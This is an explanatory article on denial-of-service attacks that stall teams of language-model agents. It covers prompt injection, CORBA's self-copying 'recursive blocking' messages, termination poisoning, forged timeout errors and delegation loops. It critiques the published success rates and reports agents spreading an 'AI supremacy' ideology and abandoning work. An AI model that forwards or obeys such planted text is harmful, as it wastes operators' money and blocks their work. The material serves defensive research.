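# Denial-of-service attacks that stall teams of language-model agents

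## What does it mean to stall a team of language-model agents?

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer system unavailable to the people who depend on it. The familiar kind floods a server with more traffic than it can handle. Teams of language-model agents, in which several AI models share a task by sending each other messages, are vulnerable to a kind that needs hardly any traffic. One passage of text, planted where an agent will read it, may be enough to make the agents repeat a message, refuse their work or never judge it finished. The operator loses the work or the money spent running the agents, even though the attacker steals nothing and triggers no unauthorised action.

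This is a stalling attack. It relies on agents reading outside material and deciding for themselves when to stop, two abilities that also make them useful.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, once. To get an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop:

1. The program assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: its standing instructions, the task and the record of what has happened so far.
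2. The model reasons about the context and writes an output.
3. If the output contains a tool call (a request to search the web, say, or to run a command), the program executes it and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the result and judges how far the task has got.
5. If work remains, the model requests another tool and the cycle repeats. If not, it writes a final answer and the program stops.

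Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, illustrates the cycle with a request to fix some failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they all pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence of plain text with no tool call, which ends the run.

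The judgement in step 4 comes from the model's own output. In Anthropic's loop, and in the very similar one that OpenAI's *Running agents* describes, the loop continues when the model requests a tool and stops when it gives a final answer without requesting one. Developers can add their own check on the result and cap the number of turns or the spending (Anthropic's kit leaves both caps off by default). Without such additions, text in the web pages and files the model reads can influence whether the loop stops.

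The context also persists from turn to turn within a session. Instructions, messages, tool requests and tool results pile up until the program has to summarise the older ones to make room. A planted passage that enters in the second turn is normally still there in the twentieth, and the model reads it again on every turn.

### From one agent to a team

A team of three agents might write short briefings. A planner splits the request into questions, a researcher looks for answers on the web, and a writer turns the findings into a page of prose. Each agent runs its own loop, and the team can connect these loops in several ways. One agent may send another a message, which enters the second agent's context. An agent may also make a handoff. In OpenAI's version, the program switches to the new agent and the loop continues from there. Or all three may write to a shared transcript that each reads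 before its next turn.

Designers choose how much each agent sees. Agents that share a transcript can all see everything in it. Anthropic's kit instead gives every subagent (an agent that another agent starts for a subtask) a fresh conversation and returns only its final response to the parent, so anything else the subagent read stays out of the parent's context.

Developers seldom build this from scratch. AutoGen, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK provide it, as does CAMEL, an older research framework in which agents with assigned roles work through a task by talking to each other. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the first four among modern agent frameworks.

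A team's communication graph shows which agents may send messages to which others. Five shapes are common, and they differ in what the team loses when one agent stops doing useful work.

| Graph | Who sends to whom | If one agent stops contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Every agent reads every message | The others can carry on, but they keep reading whatever it writes |
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | Everyone further down the line waits |
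| Cycle | A chain whose last agent reports back to the first | The round breaks; a bad message that does get through comes back to its sender |
| Tree | A manager directs subordinates, who may direct others | The branch below that agent is lost |
| Star | One central agent talks to each of the others, who do not talk among themselves | Losing an outer agent costs one contribution, losing the centre costs everything |

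The planner, researcher and writer form a chain if work flows in one direction, and a cycle if the writer returns its draft to the planner for approval. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, warns that the shape of the network can amplify a local failure because a harmful message can travel from agent to agent.

### Prompt injection

Attackers usually reach a team through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the agent's user and types the instruction. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, email or document that an agent later fetches for someone else. Indirect injection matters more for a team like the one above, because its researcher routinely opens pages written by strangers.

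Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in its architecture separates the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. According to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), the security firm Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it later that year. Rehberger contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. Developers have a precise method for preventing SQL injection, but he knew of no deterministic fix for prompt injection.

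Injected text can reach a team of agents in more places than it can reach a single agent. The agent that first receives the text, called the entry agent, may quote it in a message, and the next agent then reads it as something a trusted partner wrote. In recursive blocking, the attacker exploits this by instructing each agent to pass the text on.

### An attack on availability

Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties they break: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that private information stays private, so an injection that makes an agent email a customer list to a stranger breaks it. Integrity means that nobody alters information improperly, so an injection that makes an agent insert a scammer's phone number into a summary breaks it. A stalling attack targets availability, which means that the system is ready when its users need it.

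Rehberger remarked in 2024 that people discussed availability less often than confidentiality or integrity in connection with prompt injection. His own examples fit this pattern, with eight scenarios for lost confidentiality and three for lost availability. Availability is now better established as a concern. In September, OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, announced its new list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection again first. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "unbounded consumption" among the other entries. A stalling attack can involve both risks, since it uses prompt injection to cause unbounded consumption or a halt.

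### Why repetition costs money

Providers of language models charge by the token, a unit of text that OpenAI puts at roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Input and output have different rates, and output includes the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the company's most capable model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Input that the provider has recently processed and cached costs $1 per million tokens. On OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers, the small GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra for both input and output.

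An agent sends its accumulated context back to the model on every turn, and the operator pays for all of it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, write this out. If the first prompt has P tokens and each call adds T more, then N calls consume

N × P + [N × (N − 1) / 2] × T

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per call, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens, which at Astra's full input rate comes to 65 cents. A hundred calls use 5.15 million, or $51.50: ten times as many calls for about 79 times the money. Caching softens this considerably. If every repeated token came from the cache, the hundred calls would cost a little over $6, including the surcharge for writing to it. An attacker who can prolong a run still raises the bill faster than the run lengthens, and in a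 broadcast team each wasted message enters several contexts at once.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks the three-agent team for a page on a town's flood defences, and the researcher opens a web page that contains planted text. Three different things may happen next.

The work may stop because the researcher tells the planner it cannot help, so the planner has nothing to forward and the writer never starts. The team makes only a handful of calls, so the bill is tiny and the only damage is the missing page. Such a halt can be hard to spot from the outside, because the loop counts any reply without a tool call as finished, even an apology. Anthropic's kit does record a separate stop reason when the model itself declines a request, which helps an operator who checks it.

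Or the team may keep working without making progress. After reading the planted text, the researcher treats every source as needing one more confirmation. Each time it reports, the planner asks for another check and the researcher opens another page. After forty messages, the log shows plenty of activity, but the writer has received nothing. Termination poisoning aims for this result by persuading an agent that its task is unfinished. Hou and colleagues study a closely related fault they call the infinite agentic loop, in which a path through the program keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective condition to end it. Ordinary bugs can also cause such loops. Their tool inspects source code, and they exclude cases where the lack of progress lies purely in the meaning of the messages. That seems right, since a source-code scanner can find a missing loop limit but can't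 tell that forty well-formed messages accomplish nothing.

In the third case the user gets an accurate page, but the researcher made sixty tool calls where six would have done. The waste goes unnoticed until someone reads the invoice. *SkillBloat* (2026) demonstrates this on coding agents by tampering with skills, the reusable instruction files they load. On one very simple task, the cost of running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the model GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The attack was designed to keep the task looking complete where possible. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports a cost per query up to 658 times the normal one, with the task still done correctly, after an automated search turned harmless tool servers into wasteful ones. That experiment ran in an emulator with canned tool replies, so the multiple may well differ in a live system.

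Published evaluations often fail to distinguish these outcomes. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of attacks on the agent program OpenClaw, criticizes earlier work for rarely separating the resources an attack consumes from whether the agent completes its task and answers correctly. The first outcome would appear harmless if evaluators measured only token count, and they would miss the third if they measured only completion rate.

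The same attack can also have different outcomes depending on how the operator has set up the system. Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that text which inflates every later call will exhaust a session's budget, if there is one, and cut the task short; without a budget, the task survives and the spending continues. In the *SkillBloat* experiments, a cap on output length reduced the waste but could also keep the agent from finishing. A defence that lowers the bill may therefore do so by making tasks fail, so anyone judging it needs to know both the cost and the task completion rate.

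### From sponge examples to agent teams

Attacks of this kind predate language-model agents. In *Sponge Examples* (2020, revised 2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues looked for inputs that make a single neural network use as much energy and time as possible. They had noticed that two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation, partly because language models split text into tokens, and more tokens mean more work at each step. The sixteen letters of "Athazagoraphobia" make four tokens in a common English vocabulary. A single typo raises that to seven, and a string of the same length that alternates letters with slashes makes sixteen.

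The researchers evolved sponge examples with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most wasteful inputs of each generation and varies them. This method only requires timing the model's replies. When the researchers had access to the model's parameters, they also computed inputs directly from them. Language models proved much more vulnerable than image models, with energy use and delay often rising thirtyfold. A 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from one millisecond to six seconds. Sponge examples exploit the network's arithmetic, so they work without the model following any instruction.

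When large chat models arrived, attackers began trying to make their answers longer. *Clawdrain* traces the history of these attacks. Engorgio optimised prompts so that the model would not end its output, and CRABS caused similar waste in models whose internals the attacker could not see. OverThink planted laborious decoy problems in retrieved documents so that the model produced long hidden reasoning. Each of these attacks affected only one call, and a limit on output length bounded the damage.

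A loop removes that bound, because each call can prompt another. Rehberger describes an early trial on ChatGPT in which a tool returned text instructing the model to call that tool again. OpenAI had anticipated this and allowed only ten calls in a row. Later, *Breaking Agents* showed that hostile inputs could lead agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions. According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues, AgentDoS found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. They also cite a more recent study, *From Shield to Target*, which traces harmful text through documents and tool results into agents' messages and shared memory, where agents other than the entry agent can read it.

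## How can one message block every agent it reaches?

An agent that reads planted text may quote it to another agent by accident, and the text may get no further than that. To stop a whole team, an attacker needs a message that every reader passes on. The best-known example is the Contagious Recursive Blocking Attack (CORBA). Zhou, Li and colleagues described it in *CORBA*, a preprint of February 2025, and published a revised version under the same title in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

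The revised paper calls the intended result "denial of collaboration." Every agent the message can reach does nothing but process and forward it. The servers still respond and the agents still talk to each other, so the team looks busy, but it has stopped working on its task.

### A chain letter for agents

The attack text works like a chain letter. It is a short, polite request for the agent to send a marked passage to the other agents, and for them to forward it in turn. The marked passage is the text of the request itself. It doesn't mention violence, secrets or code. An agent that complies once only sends a pointless message, so a model's safety training gives it little reason to refuse, and the automated monitors in the paper's own tests mostly gave the message low danger scores.

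CORBA spreads because each agent passes on the whole message, including the request to copy it. In a team with a researcher, a planner and a writer, the planner receives exactly what the researcher received. A message that only told the researcher to repeat its last action many times and ask the others to do likewise might not spread as far. The planner would receive a request to repeat something, possibly without the part about recruiting others, so the request might never reach the writer. Zhou and colleagues used a message of this kind, from the earlier study *Breaking Agents*, as their baseline.

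CORBA also requires only one copy of its message per answer and relies on the team's own message-passing to repeat it, whereas the baseline requires a hundred repetitions. A language model that has to repeat something at length in one answer tends to drift into other text, a failure known as divergence. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues argue that CORBA's recursion keeps divergence from neutralising the attack.

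### The formal model

Zhou and colleagues write the communication graph as T = (A, E), where A is the set of agents, a₁ to aₙ, and E contains an edge (aᵢ, aⱼ) whenever aᵢ may send messages to aⱼ. Here aᵢᵗ(P) is the output of agent aᵢ at time t in response to a prompt P. The attacker puts the message P\* into an entry agent at time t₀.

An agent aᵢ that receives the message at t₀ is a blocked agent if

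aᵢᵗ(P\*) = R\* for every t ≥ t₀,

where the response R\* contains P\* or causes someone to issue it again. The message therefore dictates everything the agent produces from then on. CORBA needs two properties to bring this about across a team:

- **Self-sustainment.** The response makes aᵢ take P\* as its own input again at time t + 1. In the graph, this activates an edge from the agent to itself, (aᵢ, aᵢ), which the team may never use in normal work.
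- **Contagion.** The response also makes aᵢ send P\* to every agent aⱼ for which the edge (aᵢ, aⱼ) exists.

Now let Reach be the set of all agents that a message can get to from the entry agent by following edges. The team is in a state of denial of collaboration if every agent aᵣ in Reach has some finite delay δᵣ such that

aᵣᵗ(P\*) = R\* for every t ≥ t₀ + δᵣ.

This definition is demanding, because a team does not meet it if even one reachable agent goes back to work after a hundred turns. No finite experiment can confirm that the condition holds "for every t". The definition can also be too easy to satisfy. In a chain with one-way links, the last agent can reach only itself, so if the message enters there, the team meets the definition while every other agent is still working normally. The operator may not care that the others are working, because the finished product never arrives.

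Self-sustainment is the less certain of the two properties. The attack wording printed in the paper tells the agent to copy and forward the message, but contains no visible order to read it again. The repetition probably comes from the surrounding program, which sends the message back to the model with the rest of the context on every call. But if the program calls an agent only when something new arrives, it would call the first agent in a one-way chain only once. With two-way links, it would call the first agent again, because the second agent sends the same request back.

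### Six agents in a chain and in a star

Suppose six agents, A to F, form a chain with two-way links, and every agent obeys the message. In each turn, every blocked agent sends the message once to each neighbour, and a healthy agent that receives it becomes blocked in the next turn.

The message enters at A. In turn 1, A sends one copy to B. In turn 2, A sends it to B again and B sends it to both A and C, making three messages. The total rises to five in turn 3 when C starts sending, seven in turn 4 when D starts, and nine in turn 5 when E starts. F starts in turn 6 but has only one neighbour, so the total settles at ten messages per turn.

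In a star with A at the centre, the same message spreads much faster. If it enters at A, A sends five copies in turn 1, and all six agents are blocked in turn 2. If it enters at an outer agent, it takes one turn to reach the centre and another to reach the remaining four. The table gives the number of blocked agents, followed by the number of messages they send in that turn.

| Turn | Chain, entry at the end | Chain, entry third in line | Star, entry at an outer agent | Star, entry at the centre |
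|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 blocked, 1 message | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 6 | 2, 6 | 6, 10 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 9 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 |
| 4 | 4, 7 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 |
| 5 | 5, 9 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 |
| 6 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 |

The message crosses at most one link per turn. If the farthest agent it can reach is d links from the entry agent by the shortest path, full blocking cannot happen before turn d + 1. In the chain, d is 5 when the message enters at the end and 3 when it enters at the third agent. In the star, d is 2 from an outer agent and 1 from the centre. In the formal model, the delay δᵣ is never shorter than the distance to aᵣ.

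Once every agent is blocked, traffic depends only on the number of links, because each two-way link carries two messages per turn. A chain and a star of six agents both have five links, so each carries ten messages per turn. A cycle of six agents has six links and carries twelve. If all six agents write directly to each other, there are fifteen links and thirty messages per turn, in addition to each agent rereading its own copy.

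Real agents sometimes decline. Suppose that each healthy agent obeys with probability q when it first reads the message, and that an agent which declines will keep declining. Starting from a blocked agent at the end of the chain, the expected number of blocked agents is

1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵,

because the message gets to F only if B, C, D and E have all obeyed. Starting from the centre of the star, it is 1 + 5q. With q at 0.9, the chain loses 78% of its members on average and the star 92%. With q at 0.5, they lose 33% and 58%. One stubborn agent protects everybody behind it in a chain, while in a star only the centre can protect anyone else. The assumption that a refusal lasts is generous to the defender, though, since a blocked neighbour repeats its request every turn.

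### The tests

Zhou and colleagues measured the proportional attack success rate, which is the number of blocked agents divided by the size of the team, and the number of turns until that rate peaks. The rate includes the entry agent, so a message that blocked only its first reader would still score 33% in a team of three and 10% in a team of ten.

The main test used broadcast through a shared chat history. The researchers built teams of 3, 5 and 10 agents in AutoGen and CAMEL and ran them on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. They ran ten trials per setting and picked the entry agent at random each time. CORBA's results ranged from 54% of agents blocked, for ten Gemini agents in CAMEL, to 100%, for three GPT-4o-mini agents in either framework. Averaging over models and frameworks gives this picture:

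| Team size | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 83.8% | 79.6% | 4.2 points |
| 5 agents | 81.0% | 72.5% | 8.5 points |
| 10 agents | 67.9% | 47.4% | 20.5 points |

With broadcast, a message reaches every agent even if nobody copies it. That would explain why CORBA gains so little over the baseline in teams of three. In two of the 24 settings, both with three Gemini agents, it did slightly worse than the baseline, and in two more it tied. Its lead in teams of ten is harder to explain, and the paper doesn't try to. The nine healthy agents may fill the shared history with ordinary conversation, which drowns out a single bad message more easily than a growing number of copies.

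The next test removed broadcast and arranged the agents in five shapes: a chain, a cycle, a tree in which each agent has at most two subordinates, a star, and a random graph in which each pair of agents has the same chance of being linked. All the scores are multiples of one-sixtieth, which fits ten trials with six agents. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows the distance rule's result for six agents, averaged over every possible entry agent.

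| Shape | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the baseline | CORBA's turns to peak | Earliest possible turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 94.6% | 77.9% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Cycle | 88.8% | 53.8% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Chain | 82.5% | 45.0% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tree | 77.9% | 45.8% | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Random | 72.1% | 45.8% | 6.2 | depends on the graph |

The distance rule predicts the shortest time for the star, followed by the cycle, the tree and the chain. The measured times follow the same order, with the tree and the chain nearly equal. Most are about one turn above the rule's minimum, which may only reflect how the experimenters numbered their turns. This agreement is good evidence that the message travels link by link, as the formal model describes.

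The baseline's scores also support this. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it blocks no agent beyond the entry agent's direct neighbours. If so, with a randomly chosen entry agent, it should block 44% of a six-agent chain, tree or star and 50% of a cycle. The observed figures for the chain, tree and cycle are within four percentage points of these predictions, but the figure for the star is much higher, at 78%. Perhaps the star's central agent sometimes did pass the request on, which would be enough to reach every agent.

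CORBA blocked the smallest share of agents, on average, in random graphs. Some agents in such a graph may have no path to the entry agent, and the metric counts them as unblocked. The lowest single result was for GPT-4 agents in a tree, where CORBA blocked 57% of them and took 7.6 turns to peak. A few refusals near the top of the tree might explain this result, since each one cuts off a whole branch.

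In the survey *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang and colleagues call the attack "topology-agnostic". The term is fair if it means that the attacker doesn't need to know how the agents are connected. But the connections still affect how many agents are blocked, since the attack blocked 92% of the same GPT-4 agents when they were arranged in a star.

In a final test, six agents held an open conversation with no fixed speaking order. The researchers tried seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and report that CORBA blocked nearly all the agents within 20 turns.

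### Do the numbers support the claims?

The introduction to the published paper gives an average success rate of 85% on AutoGen and CAMEL, but the results in its tables average 80.1% over all 44 settings. CORBA averages 77.5% in the broadcast test and 83.2% across the graph shapes, compared with 66.5% and 53.7% for the baseline. The advantage of a self-copying message is therefore about 11 points with broadcast and almost 30 without it, so contagion matters most where the entry agent can't speak to everyone directly.

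Even the 11-point difference depends on which models are included. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, which the published version replaced with Qwen2.5-7B. On GPT-3.5-turbo, CORBA did worse than the baseline in all six broadcast settings. The widest gap was in AutoGen with five agents, where CORBA blocked 22% and the baseline 74%. With that model included, the broadcast averages were 71.0% for CORBA and 68.2% for the baseline, a difference of only 2.8 points. The published version gives no reason for the substitution.

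GPT-3.5-turbo could follow the message. In the graph-shape tests, CORBA blocked 84% of its agents on average, compared with 47% for the baseline. Something about the shared chat history seems to have interfered with the attack, although neither version of the paper explains how. A single success rate per model therefore doesn't reliably predict how a differently built team will behave.

The turns-to-peak figures in the broadcast test probably depend on the speaking order, not on the models. For CORBA they are 1.6 with three agents, 1.8 with five and 1.9 with ten, for every model and both frameworks. The figure is the same 1.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo in AutoGen, where CORBA stopped 22% of the agents, and for GPT-4o-mini in CAMEL, where it stopped 98%. The figures closely follow the formula 1 + (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of agents. This would be the expected average if the peak came in the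 first turn whenever the random entry agent was one particular member of the team, and in the second turn otherwise.

The paper also defines the metric inconsistently. Its prose describes the time to reach the maximum share of blocked agents, but its formula gives the first turn in which all n agents are blocked. In many trials that never happened, so the reported values must follow the prose. A low value can therefore mean either that the attack was fast or that it failed at once. The baseline, for example, peaks in turn 1 in every graph shape because it gets no further than the entry agent's neighbours. Zhou and colleagues warn in the preprint that a value of 1 usually indicates an ineffective attack or a very small graph.

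The average share of blocked agents also doesn't show how many teams were fully blocked. For a team of five, a score of 80% over ten trials could mean that four agents were blocked in every trial, or that all five were blocked in eight trials and none in the other two. Denial of collaboration concerns whole teams, so the number of fully blocked teams would have been a better figure to report. With ten trials per setting and no error bars, small differences mean little. In a team of five, the difference between 84% and 80% is two agents out of fifty.

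More importantly for an operator, neither version reports token counts, bills or lost work, though both describe excessive consumption of resources. According to the preprint, the researchers used AutoGen and CAMEL to let agents interact freely as a simulated society, so there may have been no assignment for the attack to ruin. The experiments show that a message can take over a conversation among agents, but not how often this would ruin a software project or a research report.

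The tests also make the attack easier by starting with the message already inside the entry agent. An outsider would usually have to plant it in a web page or document and hope that an agent obeyed it.

### Hu and colleagues' test with recommender agents

Every model in the published tables was available when the preprint came out in February 2025. The closest thing to a replication on a later model is *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), by Hu, Xie and colleagues at Oxford and Amazon. They adapted CORBA to a film recommender in which agents represent viewers and films. A viewer agent compares films, the film agents revise their descriptions, and the viewer agent updates its memory of what the viewer likes. The system had 100 viewer agents and 50 to 200 film agents, all running on Qwen3-235B, a much larger successor to the Qwen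 model that Zhou and colleagues used.

Hu and colleagues started with more than one message to one agent. They planted the text in one film agent's memory and in the standing instructions of a fixed fraction of the viewer agents (a quarter in the main experiments), then followed the system for 200 turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each remaining agent's memory contained the text. Excluding the agents that started with the text makes this measure stricter than the one in *CORBA*. The researchers tracked the rate of denial of service separately, since an agent can carry the text in its memory and still respond.

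The text spread quickly at first and then levelled off. It spread faster and reached a higher level when each viewer agent handled two or three films per turn instead of one, though two and three ended up about the same. With fewer films for the same number of viewers, the film agents picked up the text faster early on, but the later levels did not vary consistently with the number of films.

Hu and colleagues expected lower rates than in the original study because their agents rewrite their memories as summaries after each interaction, which can remove part of the message. CORBA depends on faithful copying, so an agent that paraphrases is less likely to spread it, but paraphrasing doesn't make the system safe. In another experiment on the same system, the rewriting corrected text that the attackers had altered word by word but preserved planted content whose meaning survived a paraphrase.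 A self-copying message might also survive rewording if its meaning is clear enough.

The study also adds something that the formal model of CORBA leaves out, which is recovery. In their mathematical sketch of how planted text spreads, an agent that meets k others per turn, when a fraction x of them carry the text, comes into contact with it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ.

If a quarter of the agents are carriers, an agent's chance of meeting at least one carrier is 25% in one meeting, 44% in two and 58% in three. Meetings with healthy agents help an affected agent recover, but it can catch the text again. Epidemiologists use such models for infections that people can get repeatedly. The models predict a level at which new infections and recoveries balance, whereas Zhou and colleagues define a blocked agent as permanently blocked. Hu and colleagues found that their model predicted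 some attacks much better than others, and they consider it too simple. Still, their curves show contamination levelling off, which makes permanent and total blocking look like an extreme case.

The paper presents the CORBA results as curves rather than numbers, for one data set, and leaves repeated runs with significance tests to future work. It also compares several models and finds the newer ones harder to attack, but that comparison uses a different attack, which spreads misinformation.

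### Do newer models still pass messages on?

Evidence from other self-spreading messages suggests that current models vary a great deal. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and then promote them to others. In the main experiment, six coding agents shared a project for 30 turns each. One had standing instructions to spread an ideology and could do so only by private message. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its own memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

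In one study, an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash, but failed completely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily, and Claude Haiku agents that had rejected AI supremacy adopted a passion for whale conservation. This is relevant to CORBA, whose message also looks harmless. But these ideas persuade an agent to adopt a cause, while a blocking message asks it to forward text mechanically, and a model could easily be susceptible to one and not the other. The study did not set out to stall agents, though in one of its examples they abandoned their project to work for the ideology.

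Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a second communication graph, in which the infected agent could write to just one colleague, who had to reach the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology, because it usually failed at the second hop. The researchers had developed their messages on fully connected teams, so an attacker who prepared for the two-hop graph might do better. The result still agrees with the arithmetic for the chain, where each intermediate agent adds another chance for the spread to end if agents obey only some of the time. Adding a brief warning about such messages to the agents' standing instructions made the agents almost immune. Nobody appears to have tried such a warning against CORBA.

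An attacker may not need a message that copies itself. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, stalled teams of web-browsing agents with a loop between two of them. The user asks for reviews of a product, and a shopping agent follows a link to a site the attacker controls. The site asks for the agent's role and claims that a second agent must take part in a verification. The shopping agent delegates this to a research agent, which opens another hostile site. There it reads that the shopping agent has an unfinished survey, and it hands the task back. In CrewAI, the framework used here, a delegation stays open until the other agent answers. The shopping agent issues a new request while its first is still pending, so the model provider rejects the malformed exchange and the run crashes.

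Each percentage below comes from 12 trials. Hardened prompts are standing instructions with added safety rules, such as to ignore directives in web content.

| Model | Runs crashed with ordinary prompts | Runs crashed with hardened prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the verification request as suspicious in 92% of runs and refused to continue to the second site. The success rate with ordinary prompts fell from 100% to zero between two neighbouring versions of the same model family, so results from 2025 are weak evidence of how any particular model behaves now. GPT-5.4 is newer than most of the models in these studies and entirely resisted the AI supremacy ideology, yet more than half of its teams crashed here. When the GPT models did resist, they did not warn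 the user that anything had happened.

Malla and Siby say that the attack, by design, cannot work on a single agent, because it needs a second agent to hand the task back. It also depends on how CrewAI tracks open delegations. In another framework, the two agents might keep passing the task back and forth until a loop limit stopped them.

Agents can fall into this kind of exchange without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system were prone to conversational loops that consumed resources. The agents also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

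## How can injected text keep an agent from judging its task finished?

Termination poisoning lets an agent keep working but interferes with its decision to stop, unlike recursive blocking, which replaces the work with forwarding. An agent that already has the right answer reads a planted passage, concludes that the answer needs more checking, and opens another page. Careful agents often consult a second source anyway, so the extra step doesn't look suspicious in a log.

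An agent uses the same model to read web pages and to judge its own progress, so text injected into a page can keep it from judging its task finished. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) named this attack in *LoopTrap* and tested it on eight models.

### Who decides that the task is done?

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways to end a run. In self-evaluation, used by AutoGPT and LangChain, the program asks the model whether it has reached the goal. In implicit completion, used in Anthropic's and OpenAI's loops, a reply without a tool call ends the run. External validation relies on a test, a known answer or a person to determine whether the task is finished.

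| Stopping rule | What ends the run | What planted text has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model says that it has finished | Make the model say that it hasn't |
| Implicit completion | The model replies without a tool call | Make one more tool call seem worthwhile |
| External validation | Something outside the model confirms the result | Spoil the result or influence the checker |

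Self-evaluation and implicit completion are equally vulnerable to injected text because both depend on how the model interprets its context. Xu and colleagues say the vast majority of production systems use one or the other, but they give no count.

External validation helps only if the program running the agent acts on the result. In Anthropic's example of fixing failing tests, the model still decides whether to stop after the tests pass. A planted comment in a source file might persuade it that passing tests are not enough. The comment couldn't prolong the run this way if the program ran the tests itself and ended the run the first time they passed.

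The opposite arrangement, in which the agent may not stop until a check passes, prevents sloppy work, but an attacker who can keep the check from passing can keep the agent working. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a loop as successful only if it ends with a verifier's confirmation. A step cap or an exhausted budget also ends the loop, but neither shows that the agent did the job.

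Many tasks have no test for whether they are finished. A program can check that a page on a town's flood defences has 800 words and five sources, but not that it covers everything it should.

An attacker can also falsify the agent's evidence without changing its standards for a finished task. In one attack in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), the experimenters replaced tool results with false timeout errors and an instruction to retry, up to four times per task. Retrying would be sensible if the timeouts were real. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, describes how errors reach the model as ordinary text, which lets an attacker forge them. The three command-line agents tested in that paper also had no watchdog, a separate program that detects when a loop makes no progress.

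### Ordering an agent to repeat itself

The first attempts, in *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), were cruder and aimed to make agents malfunction without asking for anything harmful. The infinite-loop attack, which later served as the baseline in the CORBA tests, used an instruction to repeat the last action many times, but the loop ran only until the agent reached its maximum number of iterations. The wrong-action attack used an instruction to do something harmless but irrelevant to the task.

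They tested most of this in an emulator, where a language model plays the part of the tools. It covered 144 tasks and more than 300 tools. The agents failed some tasks even without an attack, so the rates only make sense side by side:

| Model | Failed without attack | Failed under the loop attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude-2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

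In the emulator, the wrong-action attack raised the failure rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo agents to only 26.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tried to confuse the agents by paraphrasing instructions, swapping letters for look-alikes or appending computed gibberish, but these methods mostly left the failure rate nearly unchanged. In separate tests, showing agents examples of bad behaviour didn't work either. The most effective method was a plain order.

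In these tests the injected command came at the end of the user's instruction, where an outsider can rarely put it. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheet files. When the loop attack came from the user, it succeeded 90% of the time on the email agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent. The rate fell to 20% when the attack came in an incoming email and to zero when it came in a spreadsheet. False records planted in the agents' memory had no effect.

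They then connected agents in pairs and gave the attacker direct control of the first. One email agent passed the loop attack to another in 30% of cases, while a spreadsheet agent passed it to an email agent in 80%. The spreadsheet agent had ignored every instruction hidden in a file, yet it spread the attack more often because an attacker who controls it can shape the results it sends on. The email agent may also have given more weight to a partner's report than to a stranger's email. These are small experiments on old models, but they show that an agent's own resistance to an attack is weak evidence that other agents can safely rely on its output.

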